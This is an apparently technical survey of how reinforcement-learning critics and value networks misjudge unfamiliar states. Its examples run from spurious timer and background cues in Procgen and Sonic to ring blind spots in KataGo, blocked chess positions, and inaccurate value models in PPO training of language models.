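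Longer returns help only up to a point when the data come from other policies, because the recorded rewards reflect those policies' decisions. In one set of five tasks in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, one-step TD never succeeded. The average success rate was 38.4% with four real rewards before bootstrapping, but only 6.1% with 64.

In the most direct comparison on unseen combinations, TD learning had a slight advantage. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, had agents carry boxes to target positions on a grid. In one test, the agents trained on moves between adjacent quarters of the board and then had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD-trained DQN was almost perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse than in training. With four boxes, DQN's success rate on the new task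 fell to zero. The agents often moved some boxes ahead of others, which produced arrangements that had never occurred in training.

In another test, one of three boxes always started on its target during training, and the agents later had to move all three. Every state was familiar, but the pairing of start and goal was new. Most TD and Monte Carlo methods performed well. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both, and had a larger effect than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo targets. Bortkiewicz and colleagues measured success, not the accuracy of values, and only in a simple grid world. Still, their results show that TD learning doesn't always generalize worse than Monte Carlo learning.

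A recent theoretical result is also more favourable to TD learning. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies small ReLU critics in a family of tasks where the correct targets are quadratic functions of the state. It proves that an inaccurate estimate at a later stage can already teach useful features to the critic for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own, so the critics don't have to fit each set of targets fully before moving on. The tasks have smooth targets by design, though, and the agent explores at random and sees fresh states drawn evenly from the whole space. The proof therefore shows that bootstrapping can teach features that generalize, but it doesn't cover states missing from the data.

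The early findings partly hold. Moving targets still appear to harm what a critic learns, and critics still seem to memorize more than actors do. But critics don't inevitably behave like lookup tables, and evidence from larger critics suggests that network size can matter more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo targets.

### What a value in a new state reflects

If a critic has little interference between states, its estimate for a new state may be mostly left over from initialization or early training. An estimate that stays flat as an unfamiliar object comes into view is poor evidence that the object is irrelevant to reward, since training may never have changed the estimate for that input. If interference is strong, the estimate reflects the training states whose gradients overlap with the new state's. In the four-state example, B's estimate of 1.5 came entirely from the reward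 at A.

Competent behaviour in a new state does not confirm the critic's estimate either. The actor may have learned features that carry over to a new level while the critic relied on recognizing old levels, so the agent can play well there even when the critic's values are far off. By contrast, Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents had no separate actor and chose actions from the critic's values, so their success on new tasks shows that the values ranked actions usefully, though they may still have been numerically wrong.

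## Values tied to timers, scoreboards and backgrounds

An actor and a critic can both come to depend on a proxy, such as the colour of the background, but a proxy is more useful to the critic. An agent can often choose an action knowing only what is immediately around it. The critic has to predict the return, which also depends on how much of the episode remains, and the screen often doesn't show that.

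### Two levels that look alike at the start

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both start with the agent, the bombs and the platform in equivalent positions, and in both the best action is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.999, so the starting values are 9.77 and 9.52.

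The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. A critic that ignores colour can do no better than predict 9.65 for both, which is off by about 0.13 each time, but one that gives black a higher value than blue can get both right. Training therefore favours using the colour, although repainting the background wouldn't change the return. Heavier discounting strengthens this effect by widening the gap between the two values, which would be 7.94 and 6.11 with γ = 0.99.

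Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry. Garcin and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, it only has to sort what it sees into parts to accept and parts to reject. To predict the return, it must also know how many parts are left, which varies between levels.

### Estimates that follow the clock

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and plotted the estimated values over single levels of Ninja and three other games. On a Ninja level, the true value rises almost linearly as the agent approaches the goal. After training on 200 levels, the estimates also rose almost linearly with the episode step, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. This trend disappeared after training on 10,000 levels.

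These results concern the value output. The straight line is close to the true values on a training level, but the level-specific features behind it may be uninformative on a new level.

A second measurement supports this explanation. The opening screen of a level doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic that hasn't memorized the levels should give all opening screens similar values. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, critics trained on more levels generally gave more similar values to the opening screens of 200 training levels.

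Raileanu and Fergus also trained agents on six different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but had a larger value error in training. The number of levels probably explains both, since 10,000 episode lengths are harder to memorize than 200. So the correlation doesn't show that making a critic less accurate would raise scores on new levels.

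### Keeping level-specific features out of the policy

When the actor and critic share a network, features that the critic needs can also influence the actions. Raileanu and Fergus's algorithm DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic) gives each its own network. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so the policy network has a second task, which is to predict the advantage:

A(s,a) = q(s,a) − v(s)

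The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and it depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. In the Ninja example, the starting values of the short and long levels differ by 0.25. Wasting one step lowers the value by 0.0098 on the short level and 0.0095 on the long one, a difference of 0.0003.

A second version, IDAAC, adds an adversary, a small network that receives the policy network's features for two moments of the same episode and learns to predict which came first. The policy network learns to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, which discourages features that carry information about time.

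DAAC and IDAAC both learned from 200 levels of each Procgen game. With PPO's score on new levels set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7. The standard deviation between runs was about 6, so the gain from IDAAC's adversary is too small to distinguish from chance. On four games, DAAC also beat a version that predicted values instead of advantages and one that kept a shared network. But when Garcin and colleagues later added advantage prediction to other actor-critic algorithms, it made no noticeable difference.

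All these scores measure the policy. DAAC's value estimates still rose almost linearly over the episode after training on 200 levels. Separating the networks keeps the critic's features out of the actor, but the critic's estimates are still unreliable on new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested the effect of backgrounds directly by giving each of 1,000 screens ten different backgrounds. Overall, the advantages that DAAC and IDAAC predicted changed less than the values that PPO predicted, but advantages usually span a smaller range than values, which could explain part of the difference. They found no clear difference in how much the policies changed, and they did not test the separate value networks of DAAC and IDAAC.

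### Telling the critic which level it is in

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that hiding the level from the critic can harm training. Two levels share a state in which the agent can't tell them apart. Two actions there give rewards of 1 and 0.9 in the easy level, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is better in both. As the policy improves, the value estimate of a critic that can't distinguish the levels approaches the average of 0.6. In the easy level, the worse action then looks 0.3 better than expected, so training encourages it. In the hard level, the better action looks 0.4 worse than expected, so training discourages it.

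Their remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number that identifies the level. In a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, a critic with a separate output for each level learned two different values for the same starting state, while an ordinary critic's estimate fell between them. On the 16 Procgen games, separate outputs raised the average return on unseen levels by 40.8%. On a simulated walker, giving the number to the actor as well made returns collapse in both training and testing.

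Such a critic has no output for a new level, and Liu and colleagues discard it after training. A critic that has learned to recognize levels by their backgrounds still outputs a value for a new level.

Work on robots also suggests that the critic's inputs can matter more than the actor's. In one simulated task in *OGPO* (2026), an actor that received only images learned well when the critic received the simulator's exact state, but learning failed when the critic received only images, even if the actor received the exact state. This experiment doesn't show that incidental cues caused the failure.

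### The scoreboard in Sonic

Policies can depend on incidental cues too. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving forward. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. These all correlate with progress. The game is deterministic, so a given time tends to go with a given place in the level, and the background scrolls backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

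To test whether an agent could play using the scoreboard alone, which a saliency map can't show, Song and colleagues trained one that saw nothing else. It reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. When they instead trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

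These results concern the policy, and Song and colleagues did not report how the value estimates changed. The results show that the asymmetry is a matter of degree, because an actor can learn to choose actions based on the timer when it trains on a fixed set of deterministic levels, even though it doesn't need the timer to play Sonic well.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes the same weakness in robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations, rather than in value estimates. In two tasks that involve repeating a movement, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% and 80% accuracy. The demonstrations contained almost no pauses, so training never penalized a policy for using elapsed time to count repetitions.

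### What a CoinRun critic responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined the value output of an agent that played CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid obstacles and enemies to collect a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the discounted probability of finishing the level. The researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from its internal features. In an agent trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels, they found features that detected coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and these mostly raised or lowered the value as expected.

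Even this critic sometimes responded to the background. Its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step when a yellow-brown shape next to a wall activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent in front of a mottled background activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

To check that the features mattered, Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature from the network's weights. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other failures. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The weight edit tested the policy, which shared its network with the critic.

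An agent trained on only 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, and the features behind that estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
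|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% |

The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could partly infer the number of levels from how smooth the value curves were. The completion rates don't have these problems, but they measure the policy rather than the value estimates.

Training on more levels doesn't help the critic separate cues that occur together in every level. Each CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2% when they appear, the critic could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two solutions are equally accurate until a level has one without the other.

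### When the clock belongs in the state

A value estimate should sometimes depend on time. If every episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the remaining time affects the return and is part of the state. For example, if each step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the value is 63.4 with 100 steps left and 9.6 with 10 left, even if everything else is the same.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared a critic that received the remaining time with one that did not, on a pole-balancing task limited to 1,000 steps. The first correctly learned that value declines as the limit approaches, while the second learned a constant value, roughly the average over the episode.

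An actor can also need to know the time. In another of their examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping puts it in a trap where it gets a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, which an agent can't do without knowing the time.

Sometimes the time limit exists only to make training easier, as when engineers reset a robot often to vary its experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that the target at a timeout should then be r + γV(s′), as at any other step, instead of r alone. With this change, a simulated hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In such tasks, the time since the last reset doesn't affect the return, so a critic that relies on it is using a spurious cue.

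### Testing a cue by changing it

A cue is therefore legitimate when the thing it indicates affects the return. In a simulator, one can check this by changing that thing, restarting from an otherwise identical state, and comparing the change in the estimate with the change in the average return. Repainting the short Ninja level blue leaves the true value at 9.77, so an estimate that falls to 9.52 is using a spurious cue. Cutting the remaining time from 100 steps to 10, with the clock showing the change, lowers the true value from 63.4 to 9.6, so an estimate that stays the same is wrong.

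Changing only the clock's display is a weaker test, because a critic that correctly learned to use an accurate clock will also be wrong when the clock is false. The test shows that the critic depends on the display, but not whether that dependence was justified in training.

Researchers need to measure the returns again after changing the screen, even if the change looks cosmetic, because the policy may respond to it. If the timer jumped by 20 seconds, the Sonic agent that relied on the scoreboard to choose its actions might press the wrong buttons and lose reward. A drop in its value estimate would then be correct. If the actor and critic are separate networks, researchers can avoid this complication by giving the altered screen only to the critic.

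### Robot value models and reversed video

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar tests to models that watch a video of a robot and estimate its progress or the time remaining. The training labels often come from timestamps. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that a label equal to the fraction of the episode elapsed keeps rising even when the robot undoes its own work. The same progress can also get different labels in fast and slow episodes. A robot halfway through a task after 10 seconds gets a label of 0.5 if the episode lasts 20 seconds, but 0.25 if a later pause stretches it to 40.

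Labels that give the time to completion also depend on the robot's speed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a slow but correct robot has more time left than a fast one in the same task state. This difference is legitimate when forecasting how long that robot will take, since a value is always defined for a specific policy, but it is misleading when measuring how much of the task is done.

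In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on time to completion. If frames always arrive in order and at equal intervals, a model can count them instead of using what they show. The team tried to prevent this by sampling frames at irregular times, shuffling them, and stopping the estimate for one frame from drawing on the estimates for others.

Playing a video backwards separates time from progress, because the playback time still increases while the task comes undone. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) scores how well a model's estimates follow the correct order in each direction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 98.42 on forward video, but none of the general-purpose models scored above 76.31 on reversed video. On videos of people handling objects, the RoboBrain 2.5 model scored 80.67 forwards and 81.12 backwards. A low reverse score doesn't prove that a model relies on elapsed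 time, because reversed videos show events that never happen, such as spilled objects leaping back into a box, and may be too unlike the training data.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added more natural tests. Human operators guided robots through 35 tasks and recorded mistakes, successful corrections and failed corrections. Another test kept the same video but changed the instruction, so the correct value changed while the elapsed time stayed the same. Some models that tracked forward progress well still responded poorly when a task went backwards. Even models that interpreted the instructions correctly and estimated progress well had difficulty detecting when a robot had corrected a mistake.

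## Confident errors of game value networks in rare positions

The best Go and chess programs play far better than any human, but their value estimates can be confidently wrong in rare positions. Bootstrapping doesn't explain these errors, because the networks learn from the results of finished games. The errors are easier to confirm than in robotics, since researchers can often work out a position's exact value or play the game out.

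### How AlphaZero learns and uses values

AlphaZero, a program that learns chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, uses one neural network. For a position s, the network outputs a probability P(s,a) for each legal move a, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network's weights start out random. When a game ends with result z, which is 1, 0 or −1, training reduces (z − v)² for positions from that game. The value output therefore learns from Monte Carlo returns with γ = 1, and only for positions that arise in self-play.

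Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations with a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that move (its visits), N(s) is the total visits for all moves in s, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, it includes the network's value for that position in the averages of all the moves that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead. After the search, AlphaZero generally plays the most visited move, and training shifts the network's probability for each move towards that move's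 share of the visits.

This averaging can correct a value error. If the network wrongly gives a position a value of 0.9 but correctly gives −1 to nine positions a few moves later, the average after ten visits is (0.9 − 9)/10 = −0.81. The average stays at 0.9, however, if the network also gives 0.9 to the later positions.

### Tic-tac-toe, where every value is known

Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that we can compute the value of each under perfect play. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games and compared its value output with the exact value of every legal position. AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally, but many of its values were wrong. In about 4% of positions the squared error exceeded 3, so the value was off by more than 1.7 when the largest possible error is 2. In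 some positions the network confidently predicted a loss for a player who could force a win.

The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. When Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random legal positions, the network was trained on every position many times and made no errors above 3. The network could therefore represent the right values, but the usual training games had not supplied the data to learn them.

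The exact answers assume perfect play, so some of the low values may still have predicted AlphaZero's own results correctly. But in many positions the network preferred the winning move while its value output predicted defeat. AlphaZero's training loss has separate terms for moves and values, and it doesn't require the two to agree.

These errors were not visible in optimal play. A good player rarely reaches the positions with the least accurate value estimates, and because the game lasts at most nine moves, a search soon reaches finished games and can use their actual results. To find errors in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst, which led it into positions that training had probably covered poorly. In 100,000 games of each type, they found 10,241 endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four with squared errors above 1. The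 squared errors in these positions averaged 2.63 and 2.36, respectively, but these averages are not typical of the networks' errors because they include only positions with large errors.

They reduced these averages to 1.20 and 1.29 with two changes to training. The first was to sometimes choose moves by the value output. The second was to add rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value differed most from the original's. The errors are still large.

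### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, trains much like AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that it badly misjudges large groups that loop around and connect back to themselves. They used an opposing program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. This opponent played so poorly otherwise that it lost to amateurs, but KataGo usually lost to it:

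| KataGo's search per move | Games | Share KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

In the first two rows, KataGo followed an added rule against passing too early. Without that rule, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a level at which it is already much stronger than the best human players.

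For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted a win with over 99% confidence. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the opponent captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss, while the opponent's estimates changed slowly and were less confident.

Whether the early confidence was an error depends on the policy assumed for the rest of the game. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 and won by a huge margin, with moves that even a beginner might have found. Until then, its high estimate was right under perfect play but wrong as a forecast of its own result, because it didn't detect the danger. After move 189, with 109 moves still to be played, no defence existed and a high estimate was wrong by either standard.

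KataGo's value estimates were also wrong in a simpler kind of position when it played without search. It passed because its network predicted a large lead, which let the opponent end the game when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. In 250 such games, KataGo's value output after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The opponent's network predicted its own winning rate almost exactly (98.6% against an actual 98.8%), so a network of this type can learn to value these positions.

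To see where the ring error arises inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels. A later KataGo network, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in much the same channels when both were given the completed ring. These channels are probably connected with the error, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause it. The network does respond differently to a closed ring, even if its estimate of the group's safety is wrong.

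### Three attempted repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested them against newly adapted opponents in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, the December 2023 network lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The May 2024 network, trained on further examples, lost 56% at 65,536 visits to an opponent that produced larger, more oblong rings.

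Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated error in the December 2023 network. It gave away two stones in positions where it needed to recapture one but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. The network had trained under this rule and received an input marking the forbidden moves. It lost 91% of games this way at 512 visits, but far fewer with much more search.

Their second repair went through nine rounds of finding errors and training against them. Each new network beat the earlier opponents in most games, but the final network still lost 42% of games to the final opponent at 65,536 visits. A separately trained opponent beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repair made some errors easier for search to correct. All these opponents still relied on rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. A human would find the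 variants about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one didn't carry over reliably to the next.

The third repair replaced the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that the network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. The program learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

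The transformer misjudged rings too, even on an 11×11 board. It lost 78% of games to an adapted opponent at 65,536 visits, and 2.5% at 512 visits to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Evidently, a network with direct connections across the board still doesn't learn to judge rings correctly if training seldom requires it. Architecture may still affect how often the error occurs. *ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, significantly reduced the original opponent's average success rate from 70.44%, although Tseng and colleagues say such a hybrid is still vulnerable.

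In April 2025, the KataGo project released version 1.16.0, which records data for training networks to estimate the values of individual moves. In 2026, the project introduced transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that these networks play significantly better with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often. But the earlier networks also became stronger without becoming reliable on rings, so greater strength is weak evidence that the error has gone.

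### Blocked positions in chess

Chess programs misjudge some positions in which neither side can make progress. In one position, related to a well-known example by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has three bishops and a knight more than White, but the pawns are so firmly blocked that White can draw by moving the king back and forth. Programs tend to count the extra pieces as an advantage, although humans can see that nothing will change.

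Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 such puzzles, including variations on Penrose's positions and other fortresses, where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. They compared the network's raw value with the value after search. In one drawn position, both of White's legal moves kept the draw. The raw value predicted a win for White, and search corrected it to a draw. In Penrose's original position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses with any other move. The raw value again predicted a win, but search overcorrected this to a loss.

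Before any special training, AlphaZero's value after search was accurate enough in only 3.6% of the puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues then started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without providing the solutions, and the rate rose to 96.2%. Under the 50-move rule, a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The rate reached 100% when some of the games from puzzle positions began with this count already partly advanced, which brought the draw closer and made it easier to learn from the result.

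Two further tests measured how far this learning carried over. The first split the puzzles at random, so variations of a position could appear in both the training and held-out sets, and AlphaZero solved 88% of the 17 held-out puzzles. The second held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, and AlphaZero solved only 12%. The network had learned to evaluate particular blocked structures, but apparently not the general fact that a permanent blockade makes extra pieces useless.

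### Contradictions in Leela Chess Zero

Penrose positions are designed to be hard for computers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for errors in more ordinary positions by testing whether a chess program's evaluations are consistent. If two positions must have the same value but the program evaluates them differently, at least one estimate is wrong, even if nobody knows the true value.

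They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with a search of 400 positions per estimate. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Swapping the two players' pieces along with the side to move shouldn't change it either. The value should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and nearly the same after the move the program recommends. The table shows how often the estimates before and after these changes differed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

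| Change to the position | Positions | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and estimated a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

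The rotation test used randomly generated positions without pawns, which seldom occur in master games, while the other tests used middle-game positions from a database of real games. The higher rate for rotations fits the idea that unfamiliar positions cause more errors. But the rotation test also took the largest difference among seven transformed boards, which gave each position more chances to fail, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to find positions with large contradictions. With a search of 1,600 positions, this raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

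Stockfish, a chess program with a different kind of search, also gave contradictory evaluations, both with a neural network and with an evaluation function designed by human experts. Such contradictions are therefore not unique to learned values. Counting them gives only a lower limit on the number of errors, since two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

### What more search can repair

Search corrects errors best when their consequences come soon. Wang and colleagues' opponent could no longer exploit KataGo's early passing once KataGo used 32 visits per move. In Leela's recommended-move test, the share of differences above 0.1 was 32.9% with one position searched, 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. The improvement was steady but slow, and the last eightfold increase in search removed only about four-fifths of these differences.

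KataGo needs much more search to find winning moves in ring positions. Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and tested it on the last position in each where it could still have won. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. But these games were against an earlier version of the opponent. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time with a billion visits.

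One reason is that the network also influences which moves the search examines. Suppose it gives the saving move a probability of 0.1% and a losing move 90%, and the search keeps valuing the losing move at 0.9. With c = 2 and a starting value of 0 for untried moves, the formula first selects the saving move after about 200,000 visits. Even then, the search may undervalue the move because it relies on the network's values for the positions that follow. The same problem affects the opponent's replies, where a lost position can keep looking won if the search neglects a capture.

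The delay before the disaster matters as well. Wang and colleagues measured the shortest route from KataGo's last winning chance to the capture of the ring. It averaged 6.4 moves in a sample of games where KataGo used less search and 8.4 moves where it used ten million visits. Blocked chess positions are an extreme case, because a draw under the 50-move rule can be up to 100 single moves away. On Zahavy and colleagues' puzzles, AlphaZero solved 40.9% with a million simulations and 45.3% with 100 million. (These rates are far above the 3.6% in their training experiment. That experiment used a faster training setup that produced a weaker player, and the puzzle set allowed two error tolerances, 0.25 and 0.1, so either may account for the difference.)

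### Why these positions stay misjudged

The best-supported explanation is that training didn't cover these positions well enough. Training from random positions removed the large errors in tic-tac-toe, and self-play starting from the chess puzzles corrected most of the values for those puzzles. Self-play makes gaps in coverage hard to discover because both players share the same network. If neither player recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will try to surround one, and the results of their games won't reveal the mistake. After their transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play the likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

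Gaps in the training data don't fully explain why examples of some rings failed to protect KataGo against others. A person who understands why one ring can be captured can apply the idea to a ring of any size. KataGo and AlphaZero seem to have learned narrower rules that fit the examples they saw, as one would expect if they lacked the general concept. The two explanations are compatible, since a network without the concept needs examples of every variant, and self-play provides few.

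A commenter on *Beyond the Board* proposed instead that the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to predict, and that the search then rarely explores the moves leading to it. This fits the longer delays in the games with more search. But KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer, and one of the newer attacks on KataGo, still used ring-shaped groups. Distance alone would not explain why rings keep recurring. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would help show how much of the error comes from a program playing only against itself.

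## Value models in reinforcement learning of language models

When developers train a language model on maths problems, the model writes a complete answer and then receives a single reward, much as AlphaZero does at the end of a game of Go. A value model, or critic, is a language model that learns to predict this reward from a partial answer. Researchers can check its estimate by having the model being trained finish the partial answer many times and comparing the estimate with the average reward. These checks have shown that value models often can't tell a helpful step from a harmful one, and many developers have stopped using them.

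### Text as states and actions

The state is the problem plus everything the policy has written so far. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, so the state and action determine the next state. Every reward is 0 until the answer is complete. A program then compares the final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With γ = 1, the usual choice, the value of a partial answer is the probability that this policy will finish it correctly.

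Developers usually build a value model by copying a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest form of training, the target for every partial answer is the final reward. Every part of a failed answer therefore has the target 0, even if it ends before the mistake. The value model can learn probabilities between 0 and 1 only by generalizing across similar texts.

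PPO uses the values to give each token credit, an estimate of its advantage:

credit = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the TD error at the token itself, r + V(s′) − V(s), and the other terms are the TD errors at later tokens. With λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in value it brings. With λ = 1, the later values cancel and leave the final reward minus V(s).

### How a wrong value misdirects credit

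Suppose the policy has a 40% chance of solving a problem and then writes a clever substitution that raises the chance to 80%. The substitution's true advantage is +0.4. If the value model outputs 0.4 before the substitution and 0.3 after it, the credit with λ = 0 is −0.1, and training makes this good step less likely. If the next line is routine algebra and the value model then correctly outputs 0.8, the algebra gets a credit of +0.5, although its true advantage is 0.

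With λ = 1 and a correct final answer, the substitution receives a credit of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 whatever the later estimates are. The algebra receives 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, although it would receive only +0.2 with accurate values. This kind of error does less harm in the long run because an error in V(s) shifts the credit for every possible next token by the same amount, which adds noise without favouring any token. With λ below 1, errors in later values also enter the credit and can consistently favour the wrong token.

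*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a language model correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The model's chance of success, estimated from continuations, fell by 0.992, but the value model's estimate rose by 0.036. With λ = 0, the mistake would have received slightly positive credit.

### Measurements against continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) made the first thorough measurements in *VinePPO*, which first appeared in 2024. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on competition maths problems. They estimated the true value at each step of an answer by having the policy finish the answer 256 times, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.03. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this estimate. The value model's accuracy started low and gradually rose to about 65%.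 It made some large errors, giving high values to nearly hopeless partial answers and low values to promising ones.

When the value model had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized how answers begin, since early steps resemble the training data, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later steps.

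The usual check, explained variance, had not revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. A value model can reach such a score just by recognizing which problems are easy. If the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a model that outputs the problem's solve rate (0.95 or 0.05) at every step of an answer has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it can't distinguish one step from another.

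Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with the average result of nine continuations from each step. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, and between 70% and 90% of them were within 0.05 of the true value. Many of the true values must have been close to 0 or 1, because nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each training step took up to twice as long as with PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the value model's errors had made PPO less effective.

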